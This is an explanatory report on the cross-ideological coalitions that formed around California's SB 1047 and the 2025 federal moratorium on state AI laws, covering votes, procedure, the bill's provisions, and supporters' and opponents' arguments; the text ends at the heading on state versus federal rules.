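# Cross-ideological coalitions in US AI legislation: SB 1047, the federal moratorium and whether ideology predicts AI positions

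## The two fights and how to test whether ideology predicts positions

Cross-ideological coalitions are alliances between people and organisations that usually oppose each other in American politics. Several have formed since 2024, as US lawmakers began to vote on how far to regulate the companies that build AI. Two fights produced the clearest examples. In California, AI safety researchers, unions, women's groups and Elon Musk all supported SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. A legislature with a large Democratic majority passed the bill, but the Democratic governor vetoed it. In Washington a year later, a Republican plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws split the party, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

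On most subjects, you can predict most of an American legislator's votes from their party or their position between left and right. If the same is true of AI, the odd alliances of 2024 and 2025 were noise, and future AI laws will depend mainly on which party wins elections. Otherwise, something else explains people's positions on AI, and it would help to know what.

### SB 1047 and the moratorium

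Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable and expensive AI models of their time, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. All four sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly, the lower house, passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 to 9 a day later, according to the vote history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public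 a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous.

The federal moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. House Republicans published its text on 11 May 2025. It was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic programme, and the House passed the whole package by 215 to 214. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate struck the provision by 99 to 1, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according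 to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

Republican leaders did not drop the idea. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the Senate's decision a clear rejection but sees in the debate a lasting pressure to centralise authority, and events over the following eighteen months support this view. By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An executive order, a White House framework and a bipartisan bill followed in turn, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these efforts had produced a statute by the end of November 2026.

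| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | California Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 28–29 August 2024 | Assembly passes an amended version, 48–16; Senate agrees, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it |
| 11 May 2025 | House Republicans publish the moratorium's text |
| 22 May 2025 | US House passes the budget bill containing it, 215–214 |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate strikes the moratorium, 99–1 |
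| November 2025 | House Republican leaders consider the annual defence bill as a new vehicle |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws |
| 20 March 2026 | White House proposes a "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| 4 June 2026 | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) release a draft bill with three years of preemption |
| 23 July 2026 | They and four colleagues, two from each party, introduce the FRONTIER Act |
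| 19 November 2026 | Trahan calls for a version that leaves stronger state laws in force |
| December 2026 | State AI laws still stand; a Democratic House takes over in January 2027 |

### Preemption

Most of the events after May 2025 concern preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The rule rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. For example, *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, lists locomotive equipment among the fields that the Supreme Court has reserved for federal regulation. A state therefore cannot require an extra safety device on every locomotive that crosses its border, even if the device breaks no federal rule, so railways follow one set of equipment standards instead of fifty.

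In that example a federal rule replaces the state ones. The moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules for AI developers, and much of the argument over it was about this gap. Later proposals filled the gap to different degrees. Some would make the federal rule a ceiling, so that no state could require more. Trahan's November 2026 proposal would make it a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force.

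Adkins and colleagues summarise the general case for preemption as the argument that companies selling nationwide need uniform rules and that expertise is concentrated in federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment and that voters have more influence over a government closer to them. Neither position is naturally left-wing or right-wing. A conservative can want both light regulation of business and a federal government that leaves the states alone, but preemption of AI laws forces a choice between the two.

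### Procedures behind the votes

In both fights, procedure made the roll call, the record of how each legislator voted, less reliable as evidence of what legislators believed.

In each house, California bills pass through policy committees, then an appropriations committee, then the floor. Appropriations committees put costly bills on a "suspense file" and settle them in batches, and many bills die or change there. SB 1047 went onto the file in both houses. It left the Assembly's file on 15 August 2024 with amendments that followed talks with industry. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* notes that these included replacing criminal penalties with civil ones. Senators who voted in both May and August therefore voted on different texts.

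To pass on the floor, a bill needs a majority of all members, which is 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, and CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news outlet, found that 45 bills died this way in the two-year session that included SB 1047. Absences and deliberate abstentions are both recorded as "no vote recorded", but many are deliberate. Members call this "laying off" a bill, and it lets them avoid insulting its author or angering a lobby. According to CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting*, the average Democrat cast fewer than nine "no" votes in about 2,200 opportunities in 2025, or less than 1% of the time, compared with 22% for the average Republican.

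Missing votes affect how SB 1047's totals should be read. In the Senate, support fell by only two votes between May (32–1) and August (30–9). Noes rose by eight, but the number of missing votes also fell from seven to one. In the Assembly, 15 members did not vote, nearly as many as the 16 who voted no. Some of the 15 surely opposed the bill without saying so, and others were probably ill. Liz Ortega, a Hayward Democrat, was recovering from surgery for most of the session's last two weeks. She is not among the 48 ayes, but no one can infer her view of AI from that.

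The governor's veto came last, and the Legislature never overrode it. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than SB 1047 had won there. The Legislature also has only 60 days, not counting joint recesses, to take up a veto, under a joint rule printed in the Assembly's daily agenda (California State Assembly, 2024).

In Congress the moratorium depended on budget reconciliation, a fast track for bills that change spending, taxes or the debt limit. An ordinary bill in practice needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because ending debate takes three-fifths of senators. Reconciliation caps debate at 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass the bill (Congressional Research Service, *The Reconciliation Process*, 2025). Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass a moratorium this way without any Democratic votes.

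In the Senate, but not the House, the fast track is subject to the Byrd rule, which limits reconciliation bills to budgetary matters. The rule sets six tests. A provision fails if, for instance, it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. Any senator can object to a provision that fails, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) notes that a provision may qualify if it changes the terms and conditions on which the government spends money. A flat ban on enforcing state laws was plainly vulnerable to an objection. Cruz's version was a spending condition that required states to pause their AI laws to stay eligible for new broadband money, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted it. But the rewrite created a political problem, because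 Republican senators now had to weigh the moratorium against internet grants for their own states. Axios (2025) reported that this was one of their two main complaints. The other was that their states had AI laws worth keeping.

When debate time on a reconciliation bill runs out, senators can still offer amendments but typically get only two minutes to discuss each one. The resulting run of back-to-back votes, called a "vote-a-rama", lasted 27 hours in this case and included the amendment to strike the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1, but more senators wanted the moratorium than that count suggests. Even Cruz, its champion, voted to strike it, as MeriTalk reported. Two days later the House approved the Senate's version of the whole bill by 218 to 214, with every Democrat and two Republicans against. Neither the Senate vote on the amendment nor the House votes on the package are enough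 on their own to show whether AI unites or divides the parties.

Must-pass bills raise a similar difficulty. Congress can hardly let bills such as the annual defence bill fail, so sponsors attach unrelated provisions to them in the hope that colleagues will accept the additions. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a paper for the liberal Center for American Progress, describes House leaders considering the defence bill for this purpose in November 2025. A member who votes for a defence bill that includes AI preemption may support only its defence provisions.

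### Party, ideology and interest

Party means membership in a political party, which brings pressure to please its leaders and support fellow members. Ideology is a person's general beliefs about state, market and society, which political scientists usually place on a left–right scale. Interest is what a person or organisation stands to gain or lose, through money, constituents or the powers of an office. Often all three lead to the same position. When a conservative Republican from an oil district votes against a carbon tax, no one can tell which of the three determined the vote.

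Party, interest and ideology did not all predict the same position for Blackburn on the moratorium. Party loyalty was a reason to keep it, since it was in the Republicans' main bill of the year. But her state, Tennessee, had an interest in striking it, because it is home to Nashville's music business and had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of performers' voices. Her ideology was consistent with either position. She is one of the Senate's more conservative members, which would suggest sparing business from regulation, but many conservatives also believe that large technology companies suppress their views.

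Blackburn's stated reason included a bit of each. She told MeriTalk that the provision could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Creators are an important group of her constituents, and the mention of conservatives is an appeal to ideology. In the same statement she said Congress should first pass preemptive laws of its own on children's safety and privacy online, so she was not defending states' rights as a principle. Her break with her party was also brief. She led the effort to remove the moratorium, then voted for the budget bill. Her party and her general beliefs were the same when she made the deal with Cruz and when she dropped it, so those two alone cannot explain the reversal.

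### Four explanations

The simplest explanation of the line-ups is that people follow party and ideology on AI as they do on other issues. If so, Democrats should back SB 1047 and oppose the moratorium, Republicans should do the reverse, and the party difference (the share of one party voting yes minus the share of the other) should be large on both. Comparing members of the same party helps separate the effect of ideology from that of party. The Democrats who declined to support SB 1047 should be the more conservative ones, and the Republicans who fought the moratorium should be the moderates. Blackburn is a counterexample to the second prediction, because she fought the moratorium and is not a moderate.

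People may instead follow their interests. If so, legislators whose districts house AI companies would resist rules on those companies, and legislators whose constituents fear being copied or replaced by AI would support them. Newsom began the case for his veto by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Interests also predict something ideology does not, which is that governors and state attorneys general of either party would defend state laws against federal preemption to protect their own power.

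A third possibility is that a second ideological dimension divides both the left and the right. Civil rights did this in Congress in the mid-twentieth century, when it split northern Democrats from southern ones. For AI, the division might be between people who distrust concentrated corporate or technological power and people who trust markets and innovation. The populist right, conservatives hostile to large technology companies, would then vote with the progressive left against the business-friendly wings of both parties. If so, the same people should end up on the same side in one AI fight after another.

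The last explanation is that the issue is too new for anyone to have a settled position. Few voters had firm views on frontier models in 2024 and party leaders had sent few signals, so legislators may have followed whichever colleague, donor or expert reached them first. If this is right, the unusual alliances are temporary. Positions should shift from one bill to the next, members with similar records should disagree for no systematic reason, and the gap between the parties should widen as leaders take sides.

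More than one of these explanations could be true at once, and a single vote can rarely separate them. The third explanation predicts a left–right alliance against the moratorium, but the fourth also allows one, and so does the second if the allies happened to have something to lose at the same time. Whether the alliance recurs is a better test. If Blackburn's side of July 2025 reassembles over a defence bill or a three-year federal standard, a lasting second dimension becomes more plausible. If it splits along party lines, the newness of the issue becomes a more plausible explanation. If members leave once a bill protects their own state's laws, interest is the most likely reason.

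## Who supported SB 1047 and why

Elon Musk, the country's largest feminist organisation and a service workers' union could all support SB 1047 partly because the bill addressed more than one concern. Most of its provisions dealt with catastrophes that a frontier model might cause, while a few dealt with the worry that a handful of companies would control the technology.

### What the bill required

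The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but not the dollar amounts. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the main threshold, so the bill applied only to models that did not exist yet.

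Wiener defended this choice to the Senate Judiciary Committee by arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. He said the largest existing models lacked dangerous capabilities but showed warning signs of them, so testing anything much larger was prudent.

The bill's central term, "critical harm", meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did things that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar severity counted too. The definition excluded harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

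Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. According to the plain-language *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model and when it would shut it down, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

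Other duties would continue for as long as the model was in use. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the state Attorney General. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The bill would protect employees from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even if the company had broken no law and even if the dangerous model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

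The Attorney General would enforce the bill's requirements in civil court. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Developers could be fined only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, although a court could order a company to change its conduct earlier.

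The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford to rent computing power on the scale of the large companies. It was unrelated to testing models for danger and came from a different part of the coalition.

### How the bill changed during 2024

In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee divided the bill into six elements. These were duties on developers, checks on the customers of computing clusters, enforcement with whistleblower protection, a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division, CalCompute, and pricing rules. The pricing rules would have required companies that sold access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully or anticompetitively between customers. Start-ups often depend on a few large suppliers for both models and computing,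 so the rules would have made it harder for a supplier to favour its own partners.

The early definition of a covered model was also broader. It included any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, however little computing power it had used. By June the $100 million floor had replaced this test. Some amendments strengthened the bill. The Assembly privacy committee later removed an exemption that let developers certify a model as harmless before training it, and required outside audits from 2028.

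The largest changes came in August. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors, set the compute thresholds and charged fees. He gave a shorter list of tasks to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board. Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and they had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin presents these changes as answers to industry, academic and open-source critics. He was senior policy counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, so he had reason to make the concessions sound orderly. But the amendments also required companies to publish their protocols and audit reports, and the official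 digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the first compulsory audit was moved up from 2028 to 2026.

Many of these changes followed requests from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2024) had sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a detailed list in July.

| Provision | Before August | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | New state regulator | Remove | Removed; some powers go to an existing agency |
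| Fines without harm | Allowed | Limit sharply | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Required | Remove | Replaced by a statement of compliance |
| Uniform pricing | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Checks on computing-cluster customers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad, including contractors' staff | Narrow; exclude contractors | Still broad; lighter duties for contractors |

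### The three sponsors

In California, an outside organisation that helps draft and promote a bill is also called its sponsor. SB 1047 had three such sponsors, each with different initial concerns.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sponsor most concerned with safety, is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research organisation founded by Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher. It was worried about catastrophe, and wrote to the Assembly committee that without a law California's citizens could be in danger and national security could suffer. In the same letter it also made the economic argument, praising the bill for "leveling the playing field for academics and startups".

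Encode Justice, a youth organisation, made a similar argument about danger but added that young people would inherit the harm AI caused. Sunny Gandhi made this argument for the group after the veto, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which also gives the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's and Economic Security California Action's reasons for supporting the bill. Gandhi was concerned about large-scale harm, such as a collapse of the power grid or a biological weapon.

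Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that focuses mainly on the distribution of wealth and economic power. In the same release, its director, Teri Olle, blamed the veto on a "deep pocketed tech industry" that wanted to keep its profits and its freedom from regulation, and argued that voters did not trust companies to put safety first. Her argument for safety rules rests on distrust of companies and does not require any particular view of how dangerous the models are.

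The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how the three came together, based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. In its account, CalCompute was Economic Security's idea, and "some kind of deal" combined the group's wish list and the safety organisations' list in one bill. The blog's author openly sides with the safety organisations and admits to knowing little about the deal, so the details are uncertain. The bill's text is consistent with the account, since none of the safety duties required a public computing cluster, and a cluster would not have made the largest private models safer.

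Wiener linked CalCompute to safety. He told the Assembly committee that it would let start-ups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems, and so help to align those systems with Californians' values and needs. This is a much looser idea of safety than preventing a biological attack, but both groups of sponsors could use it to describe the bill as a single project.

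### Scientists, Musk and Anthropic

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, were the bill's best-known scientific supporters. Their support followed from a position they took in 2023, when both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That view makes it hard to object in principle to compulsory safety tests for the largest models. But Sam Altman also signed the statement, and his company, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047, so believing in the risk was not enough to make someone support the bill.

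About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They warned that the most powerful models might soon expand access to biological weapons. They also stood to benefit directly from the bill's whistleblower clause. In a June 2024 open letter, a group of current and former OpenAI employees had complained that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and had listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They saw catastrophe and corporate power as parts of one problem because they thought the companies' incentives made catastrophe more likely.

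Musk's support surprised people more, since he is a billionaire critic of regulation who runs his own AI company, xAI. But it was consistent with his earlier position on the danger of advanced AI. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and for governments to impose one if companies refused. The signatories also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Musk had a personal connection to the bill through Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, and Astral Codex Ten guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for the endorsement. Musk's politics made him valuable to the other supporters, because opponents in Silicon Valley were describing the bill as the work of Democrats who wanted to crush progress, and he was hard to describe that way.

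Anthropic never endorsed the bill without reservations. In its July letter, the company refused to support the existing text but offered to support a narrower version. It agreed that future models might cause catastrophes and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent them. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which was compulsory safety protocols, honesty about them, and liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It opposed letting the state decide in advance what a good protocol contained, because it thought the science was too young and regulators might get it wrong.

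On liability, Anthropic compared AI developers with laptop manufacturers. No court would blame a manufacturer if a terrorist used its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way of preventing this. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that the developer has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". It considered the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It was still concerned about the rules for auditors, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and the short reporting deadline. Astral Codex Ten counts the letter as support, and it did help the bill in practice, but Anthropic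 did not ask Newsom to sign. The company did endorse a successor bill, SB 53, outright, and Anthropic (2025) said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 before doing so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

### Unions, women's groups and parents

The groups furthest from AI research mostly wrote to Newsom in September 2024, after the bill had passed. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published three of their letters.

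SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, has about 160,000 members and went on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of actors. Its letter supporting SB 1047 mentioned deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses, which the bill did not address. The letter also described risks the bill did cover, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and called it "a measured first step". By late September, Newsom had signed two bills on digital replicas that gave the union much of what it wanted for its members. More than a hundred artists, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, thanked him for those laws and still asked for SB 1047. According to The Verge, they described it as a bill about "protecting everyone" and not only artists. Their request is evidence against the simplest explanation of the union's support, that it would have backed almost any restriction on AI.

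The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has around 500,000 members, based its support for the bill on the warnings of AI experts. Its president, Christian Nunes, wrote that if these experts were right, the harm would fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, including women. She also told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her, which raises money for progressive women candidates, made a similar argument and compared AI with social media, where regulation had come too late to prevent harm to children.

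ParentsTogether Action (2024), which represents more than three million families, made the same comparison. Its letter connected the two halves of the bill more closely than any of the other letters. The group warned that a few companies were building systems that might soon endanger society, and asked for both safety tests and public infrastructure so that AI would not serve "just commercial interests".

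It is harder to establish why the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) supported the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the union's California council as a supporter in June 2024 but quoted no argument from it. The final text reserved places for labour organisations in the pool from which the state would choose CalCompute's 14 planners, and it asked those planners how to make use of existing public employees. The June version had no such places, so they cannot explain why SEIU first supported the bill, though they may have helped to keep its support.

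### A shared belief or a shared opponent

Sorting these supporters by their letters alone is risky because every writer was trying to persuade the governor to sign a bill about catastrophes, and so had a reason to write about them. The supporters' actions are better evidence of their beliefs.

By that standard, the safety organisations, Hinton, Bengio, the AI company employees, Musk and Anthropic sincerely believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Hinton, Bengio and Musk had voiced this fear publicly before SB 1047 existed. Anthropic accepted legal duties on its own products, and the employees contradicted their own industry. These supporters did not all share an opponent. Anthropic and Musk's xAI were building frontier models themselves, so they were unlikely to describe the problem as "Big Tech".

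NOW, Fund Her and ParentsTogether Action relied on experts for their belief that the risk was real, as most people do with climate change, and there is no reason to think they were insincere. Their distrust of large technology companies was older and came from their own experience with social media. If the experts had changed their minds, these groups would probably still have wanted some law to restrain the companies, but the Center for AI Safety would have lost its reason for supporting SB 1047.

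Some supporters had little in common with the AI safety community except an opponent. The Verge reported that the comedian Adam Conover dismissed talk of a robot uprising but backed the bill to oppose the industry's billionaires. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten, thought this was typical of the actors who had joined, who he believed disliked AI in general and would support anything that hurt it. He urged the safety community not to form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. Astral Codex Ten partly agreed with him about SAG-AFTRA's first letter, but thought a later open letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk. Ball's description probably fits some of the actors but not all of them.

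The August amendments offer a rough test of how much the economic provisions mattered to the coalition. Wiener deleted the pricing rules. The CalCompute provision had required hiring consultants and creating a cluster, but the amended version required only a plan for one, and only if a later budget paid for it. Economic Security California Action stayed in the coalition, although it would have had reason to leave if it had joined mainly for these provisions. After the veto, its *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) still described the bill as providing access to CalCompute, which was more than the final text promised. NOW and SAG-AFTRA wrote their letters to Newsom after the economic provisions had shrunk.

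The bill's text probably mattered most at the beginning, when it gave the safety organisations and a progressive economic group a reason to work together. By September the supporters needed less from it. The amendments also exposed a conflict between them. Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove the pricing rules because they did little to prevent catastrophes. For anyone worried about concentrated economic power, those rules were among the better parts of the bill. Wiener sided with Anthropic, and the partners with an economic agenda accepted his decision. They might not accept the same bargain in a bill that was mainly about market power.

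## Who opposed SB 1047 and why

The opponents of SB 1047 were as mixed as its supporters. In late August 2024, eight organisations "from across the ideological spectrum" asked Newsom in a letter to veto the bill. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of online businesses, signed it alongside Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology industry group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent a separate letter on behalf of 14 groups, including venture capitalists, advertisers, land title companies and women business owners.

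The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) also names several prominent researchers who opposed it: Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who both supported the bill.

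The Democratic opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents Wiener's home city of San Francisco in Congress, and London Breed, then the city's mayor. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent parts of Silicon Valley in Congress, also opposed the bill.

These opponents disagreed about what should happen instead. OpenAI wanted federal rules, while Andreessen Horowitz was not sure AI needed new rules. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said he favoured regulating AI and that California could lead the way, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

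Many of the best-known objections also predate the 15 August amendments, and not all of them apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed. For example, Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). Wiener disputed this, because the perjury clause punished lying to the state, not poor foresight, but he then removed the clause anyway.

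### Regulating uses or models

The broadest objection was that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. The California Chamber of Commerce compared a model to an engine. If the law made engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and held them liable if someone did, even though the engine had no defect, few people would design engines.

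*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from Chamber of Progress, includes an example from Dean Ball, a technology policy writer. A hacker who writes poor English wants to break into a wastewater plant. He writes all the malicious code himself and asks a chatbot only for a professional-sounding email from the plant's IT director. Nothing in the request reveals the crime, and a teacher might want the same email for a lesson on phishing. Ball thought investigating the developer would be like prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

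Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The firm also argued that regulating developers directly broke with American practice. Even under strict product liability, a company is liable only once it sells or distributes a defective product, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to a developer that never sold its model.

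The bill's supporters replied that they wanted to prevent catastrophes, not just assign blame for them afterwards. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said the bill only held technology firms to the standards that apply to almost every other American product. The engine analogy also overstates what the bill required. Under the final text, developers had to take reasonable care, not provide a guarantee, and they could be fined only for breaking the rules.

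Ball's example is persuasive because the chatbot contributes little. The example is harder to apply to a model that gives an attacker expertise they could not easily get elsewhere, such as how to design a new pathogen. Someone planning a mass killing may not fear prosecution, and the developer may be the only other party able to stop them. The case for regulating only how models are used is therefore weakest for the harms SB 1047 was mainly meant to prevent.

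### Unproven risks and immature tests

Other critics accepted that a law might cover models but thought there was too little evidence to write one. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored existing harms such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). NetChoice and its co-signers called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.

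In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that the bill addressed tangible threats, such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, which need not threaten human survival. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons of mass destruction as a possible risk of their own models. On existing harms, he listed nine other AI bills then before the Legislature and noted that California usually passes separate bills on separate problems.

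The bill covered only future models, so the lack of past disasters was also weak evidence against it. The California Chamber of Commerce had another objection to this scope, which was that the bill would regulate a technology "that does not yet exist".

The argument about testing was stronger. Lofgren wrote that the standards and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Meta told Wiener that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests he had in mind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Courts often judge reasonable care by the accepted practice in a trade. AI testing had little accepted practice, so a company might test its model honestly and learn only in court that it had run the wrong tests. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that outside auditors would have the same problem.

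Wiener replied that the largest developers had already promised to run such tests, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. This put the companies in an awkward position, although a voluntary promise is easier to make because it carries no fine if the test turns out to be poor. Wiener also cited a detailed draft on managing misuse that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued in July. The bill referred to NIST's guidance and to industry practice so that its requirements could change with the science. He argued that legislators would never pass a law if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

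Lofgren had claimed that developers would have to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi called this false, arguing that the guidance was not compulsory and had already been published. The second point was too strong, since Wiener himself acknowledged that NIST's guidance was not final.

### Open-weight models

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain the models. People had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A developer cannot recall these copies or control how people use them, but under SB 1047 it could still be responsible for some of the results.

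The California Chamber of Commerce described the hardest case, in which someone downloads a model and trains it on data about biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer never used. If the developer could be held responsible for this years later, the safest choice is never to publish weights. Surman compared the bill to banning the production of raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them.

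Not everyone who made this argument was trying to defeat the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all develop or distribute open models, told Wiener that they shared his goals but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. According to Publicnow, Li called the bill "well-meaning" but expected its restrictions on open-source development to harm innovation across the country.

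Lofgren thought small companies would lose most, because they could use advanced models only when bigger companies released them. She cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese open-weight models did later overtake American ones, but SB 1047 was not the cause, because it never became law.

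Wiener and Gandhi gave two answers. First, a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. For downloaded models, this mostly addresses Lofgren's warning that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. Second, anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model would become responsible for the new version.

The second answer leaves a gap, because retraining a model for a dangerous purpose might cost far less than $10 million, and the original developer would then remain responsible. The developer would owe only reasonable care, but no court had decided what that means for a product whose safeguards any user can remove. This was probably the opponents' best argument against the bill's text.

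### State or federal rules

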